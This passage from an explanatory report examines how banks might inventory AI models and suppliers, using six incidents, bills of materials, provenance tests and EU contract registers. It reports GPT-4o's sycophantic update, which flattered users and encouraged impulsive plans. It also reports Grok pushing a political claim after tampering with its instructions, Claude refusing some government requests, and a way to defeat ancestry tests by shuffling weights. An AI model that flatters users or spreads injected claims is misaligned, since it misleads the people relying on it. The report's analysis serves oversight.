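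A bank's inventory would have shown the correct name before and after such a takeover. Recording the exact revision of the files, or their hash, is more useful, but it helps only if the software is set to load nothing else. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend fixing the revision in the code or keeping a private copy. The complaints vendor is safe if it works from a copy that it downloaded once and checked, but exposed if its servers fetch the base model again whenever they restart.

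The inventory becomes useful after a warning, when the bank has to find every product that uses the affected model name. The bank would need to search by base model, because a vendor that got the model through Google's catalogue might have recorded only Google as the source.

### A bad release of connecting software

LiteLLM is a software package that lets an application send requests to hundreds of language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it containing code that stole passwords and access keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they had probably taken over a maintainer's account on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The company traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its releases.

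The research company FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The attackers had made a mistake that crashed infected machines. The security company Trend Micro (2026) thinks nobody would have noticed the attack without that mistake.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, reports that PyPI blocked the package at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. The difference affects how much of its logs a customer needs to search. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM told users to check any installation made before 16:00.

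Companies that had locked LiteLLM to a specific version were safe, and so were users of its official packaged server, which locks its own version. A company could be affected without ever choosing LiteLLM, because other AI software installs it automatically.

A list of models would not have helped here, because no model changed and LiteLLM is not a model. The scorecard's entry had a field for other models it relied on, but this incident required a list of the product's software, which an AI bill of materials would include. Affected customers had to replace every password and key on the machine.

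A supplier's contact details might not have helped either. About two and a half hours after the upload, FutureSearch noted that someone using the owner's account had closed the public report of the problem and that hundreds of automated comments were burying the discussion. A customer who relied on the supplier's page for warnings could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### An update that made a model flatter its users

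On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the part of training that had limited flattery.

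The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the version anyway, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

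GPT-4o's behaviour therefore changed three times in six days, but an inventory entry with that name would have been correct throughout. A field for the supplier's latest change would have stayed empty at first, because OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and did not announce the update in advance.

Repeated testing was the control that could have caught it, if a customer had tested often enough and for the right thing. A bank that reran its old complaints through the assistant every Wednesday would have tested on 23 and 30 April and missed the episode. Even daily tests might have missed it if they covered only fees, deadlines and refund promises. A good measure of sycophancy for the complaints assistant would be how often it agrees with a customer whose complaint the bank had rightly rejected.

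The update was to ChatGPT itself. A company using a fixed, dated version through OpenAI's API would probably have kept the behaviour it had tested.

### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its standing instructions so that it gave a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI already had a review process for such changes and that whoever made this one bypassed it.

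The weights were the same before and after, so a list of models would not have helped. A version number or hash for the instructions could have revealed the change, but only if software regularly compared the text in use with the text that reviewers had approved. Preventing the change would have required a limit on who could edit the instructions, like the one the 2011 guidance called for on a model's code. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, which makes the May change the second such incident in about three months.

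After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. Publication lets outsiders see changes but doesn't stop the company from making bad ones. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July, users complained of a shift to the right after xAI told Grok to assume that views from the media were biased.

A similar change to the complaints assistant's instructions would be less visible. The bank would depend on its own staff to notice it, or on customers claiming refunds the assistant had promised them.

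### A coding model with an unnamed parent

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. A developer soon found evidence that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with revealing this. Moonshot confirmed it the next day in a post quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. The post congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks, which hosts models.

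Nobody has reported any harm to Cursor's customers, and Cursor appears to have had permission. The omission mattered because a bank whose programmers used Composer 2 could have mistakenly told an examiner that it used no Chinese technology.

A list of models would have included "Composer 2, from Cursor", which was accurate but of little use because it didn't name the base model, Kimi K2.5. A "base model" field would have prompted someone to ask, but Cursor would still have had to answer. The important control is therefore a contract term that requires the vendor to name the base model. A customer who learned Composer 2's base model could reuse the answer for Composer 2.5, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it also starts from Kimi K2.5.

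Cursor employee Lee Robinson defended the company by saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. That is about nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold, so if Cursor offered the model in the EU, it would probably count as the provider of the modified version. "Provider: Cursor" would then be legally correct, but the bank's answer about Chinese technology would still be wrong.

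### An order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Departments already using them, including the Department of Defense, had six months to phase them out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the department later narrowed the contractor ban to cover only work on defence contracts.

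Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under another law. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because its built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

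Whoever is right, thousands of officials and contractors suddenly had to find out where they used one supplier's models. An inventory suits this case best of the six, and US civilian agencies already published yearly inventories of their AI uses. Government Executive (2026) counted 25 mentions of Claude in the 2025 lists.

FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* checked 20 agencies' lists and found Claude or Anthropic in about half, which it called "almost certainly an undercount". Some entries were very good. NASA named two chatbots and the version of Claude each used. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a security tool from Andesite AI and recorded that it reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service, so a search for "Claude" would find the tool even though Anthropic didn't sell it.

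Other entries left out the model or its maker, and a tool could appear under the name of a cloud company that resells Claude. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, though about 100 Treasury engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code. The lists also excluded the Department of Defense, which had issued the strictest orders.

Defence officials therefore had to build their list after the ban. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find all use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies build on one another's products, so users may not know that an application relies on Claude. General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) told the defence company's own suppliers to review its orders, comply, and answer any questions quickly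 and accurately.

Contractors also had to certify that they had complied. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports a warning that they might struggle to be sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic, Claude's maker. A list of models would not help, because that code is not a model. Once the ban covered only defence work, a contractor needed to know where Claude was used and which contract each use served.

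Agencies had to replace Claude as well as find where they used it, and replacing it was easier for those with an alternative ready. A Treasury spokesman said the department's engineers moved to rival products without much difficulty. The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several companies' models and could remove one of them. It was less clear what NASA's two chatbots could switch to.

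Agencies may also need to restore a model they have removed. Breaking Defense noted that a court could make the defence agencies and their contractors undo much of their removal of Claude. But the Office of Personnel Management deleted Claude from its list after it stopped using the model, FedScoop reported. This case is a good reason to keep recently retired models in an inventory, as the 2011 bank guidance recommended.

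The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with Claude refusing some requests, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one made for government. An inventory entry that listed only "Claude" would not have distinguished the two versions. The court also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter a model once it was running on defence systems. A new version had to replace the old one completely, after the department and its cloud suppliers had tested it. The assumption that a model changes only when its owner changes it was therefore close to true for the department, but ChatGPT's users could not have relied on it.

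### Would a list of models have helped?

The table assumes a plain list of each model's name, supplier, owner and purpose. Its second column gives the extra field that would have been most useful.

| Case | Most useful extra field | What a plain list of models would have done | What mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face names, 2025 | Exact revision or hash of the base model | Helped the response | Loading only a fixed revision or a private copy |
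| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Other software in the product | Nothing | Fixed software versions; replacing passwords and keys |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Date of the supplier's last change | Helped the response a little | Frequent tests for the right behaviour |
| Grok, May 2025 | Version or hash of the instructions | Nothing | Limits on who can edit the instructions |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | Base model | Nothing, unless Cursor had named Kimi | A duty on the vendor to disclose |
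| Claude ban, from February 2026 | Base model and cloud supplier for each use | Helped the response | An alternative that was ready to use |

A plain list of model names would not have caught any of the six incidents. Most of the names would have been correct, and the problem was something they did not cover. The incidents show that a complete inventory does not prove safety, but they are a weaker argument against the inventory itself, because supervisors always meant it to be used alongside validation and monitoring.

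The list was most useful for finding where an organisation was using a particular component. That need came up on the first afternoon of the Claude case, and it would come up again if a stranger took over a model's name or a developer found a flaw in its base model. For the complaints assistant, the bank would need the answer within hours, which is too soon to get it by writing to every vendor.

Extra fields would have helped in all six cases, though some would have helped only if software acted on them. A hash recorded in a form does not stop a server from later loading a different file. The bank could reasonably leave such details in the vendor's deployment system if its own entry records where they are and who has checked that the system enforces them.

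### How far six cases can be trusted

Lists were useless in three of the six cases, but the cases were chosen to differ, so the table cannot show how often a list would help in practice. None of the six centres on a bank.

Reported incidents are also the ones that someone noticed and had a reason to publish. The LiteLLM attack crashed machines, and Grok's answers were public. If a host compressed a model and this made the model's letters slightly worse, the change would probably never appear in the news. Inventories' successes are just as hard to see, because a bank that gets a warning, searches its list and fixes two products has little reason to announce it.

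Some companies that report incidents also sell protection against them. Palo Alto Networks advertises its security assessments in the same article as the Hugging Face research, and Trend Micro sells security software, so both have a reason to stress the danger. But the Hugging Face demonstration worked on two large companies' services and led Google to change its procedures, which is better evidence than a vendor's warning alone.

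Suppliers have the opposite incentive, to play incidents down. LiteLLM estimated a much shorter exposure than the health service gave in its alert, and the figure for Kimi's share of Composer 2 comes from Cursor itself. Outsiders would also struggle to check xAI's explanation that one unauthorised person was to blame. OpenAI's account is more convincing because the company admits it ignored its own testers, but it is still describing its own mistake.

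The Defense Department may already have better evidence. Its contractors had to search their systems for Anthropic's models and report what they found. The department could compare those reports with the contractors' earlier records to count the products whose reliance on Claude had gone unrecorded, the kind of figure no survey of banks has produced.

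## Would lists of uses, components or suppliers work better?

Officials searching for Claude had to find out what it was used for, which products contained it and who had sold those products. Some existing lists are organized around these questions. US federal agencies list their uses of AI, software companies list the components of their products, and EU financial firms list their technology suppliers.

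### What federal agencies use AI for

A use-case inventory has one entry for each purpose an organisation uses AI for, regardless of which models it uses. US agencies must publish one every year. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made this a legal duty, FedScoop reported. Agencies must include systems that are still in development or have been decommissioned, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The current instructions are in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Federal Reserve advises banks on listing their models, but it lists its own AI by use in its *AI Use Case Inventory*, which follows the same memorandum.

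Fifty-six US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before (Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026)). About half, 1,818, were in use or on trial (Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026)). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that generative AI use cases at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 between 2023 and 2024, while all AI use cases at those agencies roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110.

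Some of this growth comes from better reporting. NASA listed 425 uses for 2025, up about 2,260%, according to FedScoop. That implies it listed only 18 a year earlier, and it would account for more than a fifth of the government's increase. A researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the rise was probably due to new uses, better reporting and NASA.

Unlike a list of models, a list of uses can show what each agency uses its models for. Brookings sorted the entries by purpose and found that 54% of the Justice Department's entries supported law enforcement and 45% of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs supported health and medical services. The same language model could help a detective and a payroll clerk, so its name alone wouldn't show which kind of work it supported.

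### What auditors found missing

In December 2023, GAO published an audit of 23 civilian agencies' inventories. Five agencies had provided comprehensive information, and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. GAO told those 15 to correct their entries.

The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency kept an internal one in 2024 but did not release it, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. A senator asked why the agency had not reported some uses when it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect loan fraud. Its first public list, in March 2026, had seven entries, all at an early stage.

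Other omissions are legal. The IRS had 126 active use cases in June 2025, but 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the public could see fewer than half. Such omissions matter less for a bank, whose examiners can read confidential entries.

Agencies also disagree about which uses are "high-impact" and so must meet minimum risk management standards. FedScoop found that the number of high-impact uses that agencies disclosed varied substantially. Two departments could list the same tool, and only one would have to meet those standards.

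The combined list was also late. OMB wanted the 2025 entries by 4 November, but the government was shut down over a budget dispute, FedScoop reported. OMB published the list on 14 April 2026, more than six weeks after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

The main weakness of a list of uses, which that order exposed, is that an entry can be accurate without naming the model. If a bank listed only the complaints assistant's four uses, it would know whom to call when a letter went wrong but not which other products had the same fault.

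### The MindForge handbook

Project MindForge, a consortium assembled by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), also recommends an inventory of uses. According to the law firm Linklaters, the 17 considerations in the consortium's handbook for executives include being able to record and maintain core information on AI use cases, and capturing changes to those use cases so that staff can trace and review those changes.

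The longer handbook, written for practitioners, advises banks on AI they buy. Fintech News Singapore reports that vendors tend to refuse requests for details of their training data. The consortium suggests first asking the simpler question of whether each existing vendor's product includes AI or connects to it, especially when a contract comes up for renewal.

Vendors then fill in an "AI Card", a standard form covering the model, its intended use and limitations, how the bank can monitor it, and its training data. If a vendor leaves gaps, the bank can test the product more heavily, ask for an independent auditor's report, or accept a promise of compensation, which pays for harm but doesn't prevent it. The consortium encourages firms to adapt the card, and a bank's card should identify the base model and the exact version.

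DBS, Singapore's largest bank, supplied one of the case studies. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* (Yeo, 2026) reports that DBS checks each AI use against legal, security and ethical requirements, rates how important the use is, and tracks all its AI models in a central repository throughout their lives. One example is CodeBuddy, an assistant that helps the bank's programmers write code, which DBS introduced in phases with strict data controls and human oversight.

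A bank that starts from uses still keeps a list of models. Keeping both makes sense because a committee can judge whether the bank should use AI to write code without knowing the model's version number, but an engineer looking for a faulty version needs it. The case study is DBS's own account of its controls and doesn't measure how complete the repository is.

ASIFMA (2026), a finance industry trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia, had already told MAS that an inventory with full details of every use, model, system and third-party feature would create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It wanted full entries only for higher-risk uses. It also warned that the inventory could become unmanageable if firms had to list every agent running on the same system separately.

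ASIFMA's point about agents is a good one, although its members have an interest in a shorter list because they would have to do the work. If employees can ask a general-purpose assistant to do anything, the bank has no obvious way to list its uses, and an entry such as "helps staff with their work" sets no limits. The bank would have to restrict the assistant's data and actions instead, as the US bank supervisor, the OCC, suggested in November 2026.

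### Bills of materials

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* calls a software bill of materials, or SBOM, a "nested inventory" of the elements in a piece of software, meaning that each component can have its own list of components. When researchers find a flaw in a small package, a company can search its SBOMs to find every product that contains the package, including products whose makers never chose it directly. Customers needed this kind of list after the attack on LiteLLM.

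An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets as well as software. Engineers usually write one in SPDX, a format maintained by the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, a format from the software-security charity OWASP. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since 2023. It treats a model as a type of component, and a vendor can attach a description and a "pedigree" naming the models it was derived from. SPDX added AI and datasets in 2024, and it records a model and its data as separate items joined by a labelled link such as "trained on". Software can read both formats, so a bank could load a vendor's file directly into its own records.

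The most detailed official advice on what to include comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies work with the European Commission. It recommends 50 minimum elements in seven groups: the record itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. Several address problems described earlier in the history of the complaints assistant. An entry can name more than one producer for a model, such as the company that trained it and another that fine-tuned it. A model's description should give its lineage, including any predecessor that a company fine-tuned or distilled.

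Here is part of such a record for the complaints assistant, assuming the vendor writes the record and accesses a closed checking model through a cloud company.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record author | The vendor |
| System and version | Complaints assistant, release 4.2 |
| System components | Drafting model, checking model, document store, search software, connecting software |
| Drafting model: producers | The developer (original training); the vendor (fine-tuning) |
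| Drafting model: lineage | Fine-tuned from the developer's 8-billion-parameter model; earlier ancestors unknown |
| Drafting model: hash | Recorded for the vendor's weight file |
| Drafting model: licence | The developer's open-weight licence |
| Fine-tuning data | Old complaints and replies; private; contains personal data |
| Original training data | Link to the developer's public summary; otherwise unknown |
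| Checking model: producer and version | A second developer; version given only as an alias |
| Checking model: hash | Unknown |
| Infrastructure software | Serving package and its version |
| Known vulnerabilities | Link to the vendor's security page |

The G7 agencies tell authors to write "unknown" if they have no access to a model's file or if the producer gives no version. An "unknown" is more useful to the bank than a blank, which could mean that nobody looked.

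The record still omits some of what determines how the assistant writes. None of the 50 elements is specifically for standing instructions, so a vendor could follow the guidance closely and still leave out the line that forbids refund promises. The record also has no place for the bank's approved purpose, its owner or its validation results. The agencies considered adding the system's level of autonomy but decided against it for now. They also warn that a bill of materials does not protect anyone by itself, and that firms need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security alerts.

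All of this is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with the EU AI Act, whose parallel duties will bind companies. The law firm thinks a good record could still help them comply with the Act. The guidance will also keep changing as AI does, according to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's notice, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). In July, agencies from more than a dozen countries updated the advice for ordinary software in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 elements supplement such general advice.

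### How complete are they?

The programs that write these records make mistakes even for ordinary software, where components are well defined. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu and colleagues ran four popular programs on the same open-source projects. The lists differed, and all four programs left out components. The researchers also showed that an attacker could write a project's files so that the programs missed a malicious package.

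For models, most of the missing information was never written down. OWASP offers a tool that reads a model's Hugging Face page, produces a CycloneDX record and scores the record's completeness. It can use only what the uploader published, which often leaves out the datasets and the parent model.

A high score can also mislead. Before anyone identified Kimi K2.5 as the base of Cursor's coding model, a record naming Cursor as the only producer would have passed a test that counts filled fields. Such a test also gives a missing licence the same weight as a missing base model, although a bank responding to a security warning needs to know the base model far more urgently.

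A complete record, by contrast, would be too long. Olmo 3 Instruct was built from hundreds of known components, and few complaints-handling vendors would want to check a list that long after every release. A practical record would trace the weights back to the first ancestor model and summarise the other components.

### Testing a model's ancestry

If a vendor does not know or will not name its model's parent, a statistical test may help. The best tests need the weights.

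*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, whose order depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so a fine-tuned model's units still line up with its parent's. The test measures how similar two models are, shuffles the units of one of them, and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the real order should match no better than a shuffled one. The chance that unrelated models would match better in the real order than in all of 999 shuffles is one in 1,000.

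This test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models, which make 210 pairs. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could defeat it by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Another test compares the units' activity instead of their order, so it still works after shuffling, but it doesn't give an exact error rate.

A bank usually sees only the answers a vendor's model gives. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested whether answers alone can show that one model was derived from another. They gave two models the same prompts, counted how often both chose the same next word, and compared that rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated. Across more than 600 models, 5% to 10% of the relationships the test reported were wrong, and it missed 10% to 20% of the real ones. The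 largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may differ for the much larger ones that many vendors use.

A bank screening its products should expect a larger share of false alarms. Suppose 10 of its 200 AI products are built on a model with a newly discovered flaw. If a test detects 85% of those products and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag eight or nine of the 10 and about four of the other 190. The bank could use these results to decide which vendors to call first, but they aren't reliable enough to accuse a vendor of breaking a licence.

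Wrappers make the test harder because their instructions and filters change the model's output. The bank cannot remove the wrapper itself, so it could ask the vendor to do so, run the test and share the result. None of these tests reconstructs a model's whole lineage, because someone has to suggest a possible parent model and have a copy of it, or at least access to it.

### The EU's register of technology contracts

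The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts with technology suppliers. Firms must mark the contracts that support "critical or important" functions, meaning functions whose failure would seriously harm the firm or its ability to obey the law.

The register is a set of linked tables in a standard format. Separate tables list contracts, suppliers and the functions that depend on them, and reference numbers connect the rows. Suppliers that are companies have official identification codes, so supervisors can tell that two banks use the same supplier even if one wrote its full legal name and the other an abbreviation. Banks' model inventories have nothing comparable.

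Firms record subcontractors by rank. The company that contracts with the bank has rank 1, its own supplier has rank 2, and so on. A firm has to list only the subcontractors that effectively underpin a service for a critical or important function. If the bank decided that answering complaints was such a function, the drafting model's supply chain might look like this.

| Rank | Company | What it provides |
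|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor | The complaints assistant |
| 2 | The host | Computers and software that run the model |
| 3 | A data-centre company | Space and power for the host's computers |
| Not listed | The developer | The open-weight model, which the vendor downloaded |

The register's first big use was to identify suppliers whose failure could hurt the whole financial system. In 2025, national supervisors sent firms' registers to the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. The authorities combined them and assessed how many firms relied on each supplier, how important those firms were, how much their critical functions depended on it, directly or through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they named 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can now inspect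 these companies, none of which is a bank, and make recommendations to them.

This is a real achievement for an inventory, because thousands of firms filled in the same form and supervisors learned something that no single firm could have told them. Firms needed practice to fill it in well. In a 2024 trial, only 6.5% of the registers the authorities analysed passed all 116 data-quality checks, though half of the others failed fewer than five.

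### Could the register reveal a shared base model?

DORA's register would probably not show that many firms depend on one base model. Suppose 100 banks buy AI products from 25 vendors, four banks to each vendor, and every vendor has fine-tuned the same open-weight model. Supervisors would see 25 small suppliers, none of which looked critical, and the register would not list the base model's developer.

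The register works better for closed models. A vendor that buys access directly from a developer has a contract with it, so the developer can appear at rank 2. But if the vendor buys the same model through a cloud company, the listed chain may end with the cloud company. Some firms might then name the developer and others only Microsoft or Amazon, even though they all used the same weights. None of the 19 critical providers was a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. That may be because banks did not yet rely on them enough, or because firms recorded them under another company's name.

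Even when a developer appears, the register identifies a company and a type of service, such as software that runs in the cloud. The 19 types of service on its list do not include AI models. So a supervisor could learn that 60 banks depend on a developer without knowing whether they all use the same model.

The EU could fix part of this cheaply by adding a field for the base model and its version to contracts that involve AI. The answers would be unreliable at first because vendors would supply them. But vendors would have more reason to find out what their products contain if every bank in Europe asked the same question each year.

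### Different models, similar mistakes

Shared dependence would matter less if fine-tuning made each company's version fail differently. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 2% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject the same eight good applicants in a million. If they make the same mistakes, all three reject the same 20,000 in a million, and those people may have nowhere else to borrow.

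In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether decision-makers who share training data or a foundation model make errors about the same people. Training separate models on the same data reliably made these shared errors more common. Adapting the same foundation model had mixed results, and the method of adaptation made a significant difference. A shared base model is therefore a reason to check for shared errors, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

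Using different models may not help as much as a bank would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

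That finding affects the complaints assistant's second model. The vendor may have chosen a checking model from another developer to catch errors the drafting model missed. If both tend to misread the same clause in the fee schedule, the checker will approve the mistake. Even if an inventory showed that the two models have different names, developers and ancestors, the bank would still have to test whether they make the same mistakes.

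Financial authorities have begun to consider the wider problem. A consultation report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, covers concentrated supply chains and correlated behaviour caused by shared models. EthicAI, a company that sells independent reviews of AI, commended the report for covering these topics. A register of base models would help a body like the Board decide where to look first, though it would understate how alike the models are.

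### Linking the lists

A bank could keep four short lists and link them, so that each covers for what another leaves out.

| Layer | One record for each | Main fields | Who keeps it up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Approved purpose | Owner, users, restrictions, harm if it fails, backup plan | The department that uses it |
| Configuration | Combination actually in service | Hash of the weights, versions of the instructions and documents, date and result of the last test | The vendor's software and the bank's validators |
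| Base model | Version of a base model | Developer, known ancestors, licence, known flaws, retirement date | A central AI team |
| Supplier | Company in the chain | Contract, rank, notice period, emergency contact | The purchasing department |

Every use record links to the configurations that serve that use. A configuration record links to its base models and to the companies that supply or run it. The bank writes each fact once and finds it through the links.

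Suppose a developer announces a flaw in one of the two base versions behind the complaints assistant. That version could appear in 30 of the 60 possible configurations, but the bank has records only for the 12 it runs. The bank searches those records and finds that seven configurations use the flawed version, for drafting, summarising and translating. The head of complaints can switch those three uses to the other version, or to people, and leave the sorting of complaints unchanged. The bank could also search in the other direction, tracing a bad letter through its configuration to the version of the instructions that produced it.

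Much of this already exists, but in separate pieces. DBS assesses uses and tracks models, and one of the banks that MAS reviewed built an inventory of uses that drew on its other records. DORA already requires European banks to record the supplier layer. A vendor's bill of materials could supply most of the configuration and base-model records. The OCC has suggested linking permitted uses to ownership and provenance. No bank appears to have published a test of all four layers together, so the case for combining them rests on these separate examples.

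### What it would cost

In this estimate for a hypothetical bank with 300 AI uses, the work of keeping a list current depends mainly on how often the listed items change and how many of those changes software can record.

| Layer | Records | Work on each record in a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 300 | One review of an hour | 300 |
| Configuration | 600 | Four changes at 15 minutes each | 600 |
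| Base model | 40 | Three hours of checking warnings and retirements | 120 |
| Supplier | 80 | Four hours on contracts and contacts | 320 |
| Total | 1,020 | | 1,340 |

At about 1,600 working hours a year, that is less than one full-time job. But this estimate assumes that vendors send each change in a format the bank's software can read. If staff have to chase vendors and type in the answers, and each change takes an hour, the configuration layer alone takes 2,400 hours and the total rises to 3,140, or about two full-time jobs. Setting up the records would take extra time.

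Testing would probably take far more time than record-keeping. Marking 3,000 letters by hand takes 250 hours, almost as long as the yearly review of all 300 uses. So the bank should judge the inventory partly by how many unnecessary tests it prevents.

ASIFMA's proposal to keep full details only for higher-risk uses would reduce the work further. If a fifth of the uses qualified, the bank would need about 120 full configuration records instead of 600, and updating them by hand would take 480 hours. The bank should still record the owner, supplier and base model for every other use. Otherwise, it would not know which low-risk products were affected if a base model turned out to have a serious flaw.

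### Is this only a larger inventory?

A sceptic could fairly object that the four layers are a model inventory with more columns. The bank would still depend on vendors for most of what it records about other companies' models, and a new table won't help if vendors don't know which models their base model was derived from. More records also mean more entries that can go out of date. A wrong link could be worse than a missing one, because staff would trust the search and stop looking.

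Much of that is right. The design still needs contract terms that require vendors to disclose changes, and tests that catch undisclosed ones. A small bank with five AI products could manage with a spreadsheet and a good contact list.

For a large bank, linking the lists does make the records more useful. If 25 uses share a base model and the developer announces its retirement, someone has to find and correct 25 entries in a flat list. With linked lists, the bank corrects one record. If the vendor behind those uses refuses to name the base model, the bank can record it once as "unknown" and link that record to all 25 uses. It can then consider how many uses are affected when it decides whether to renew the contract.
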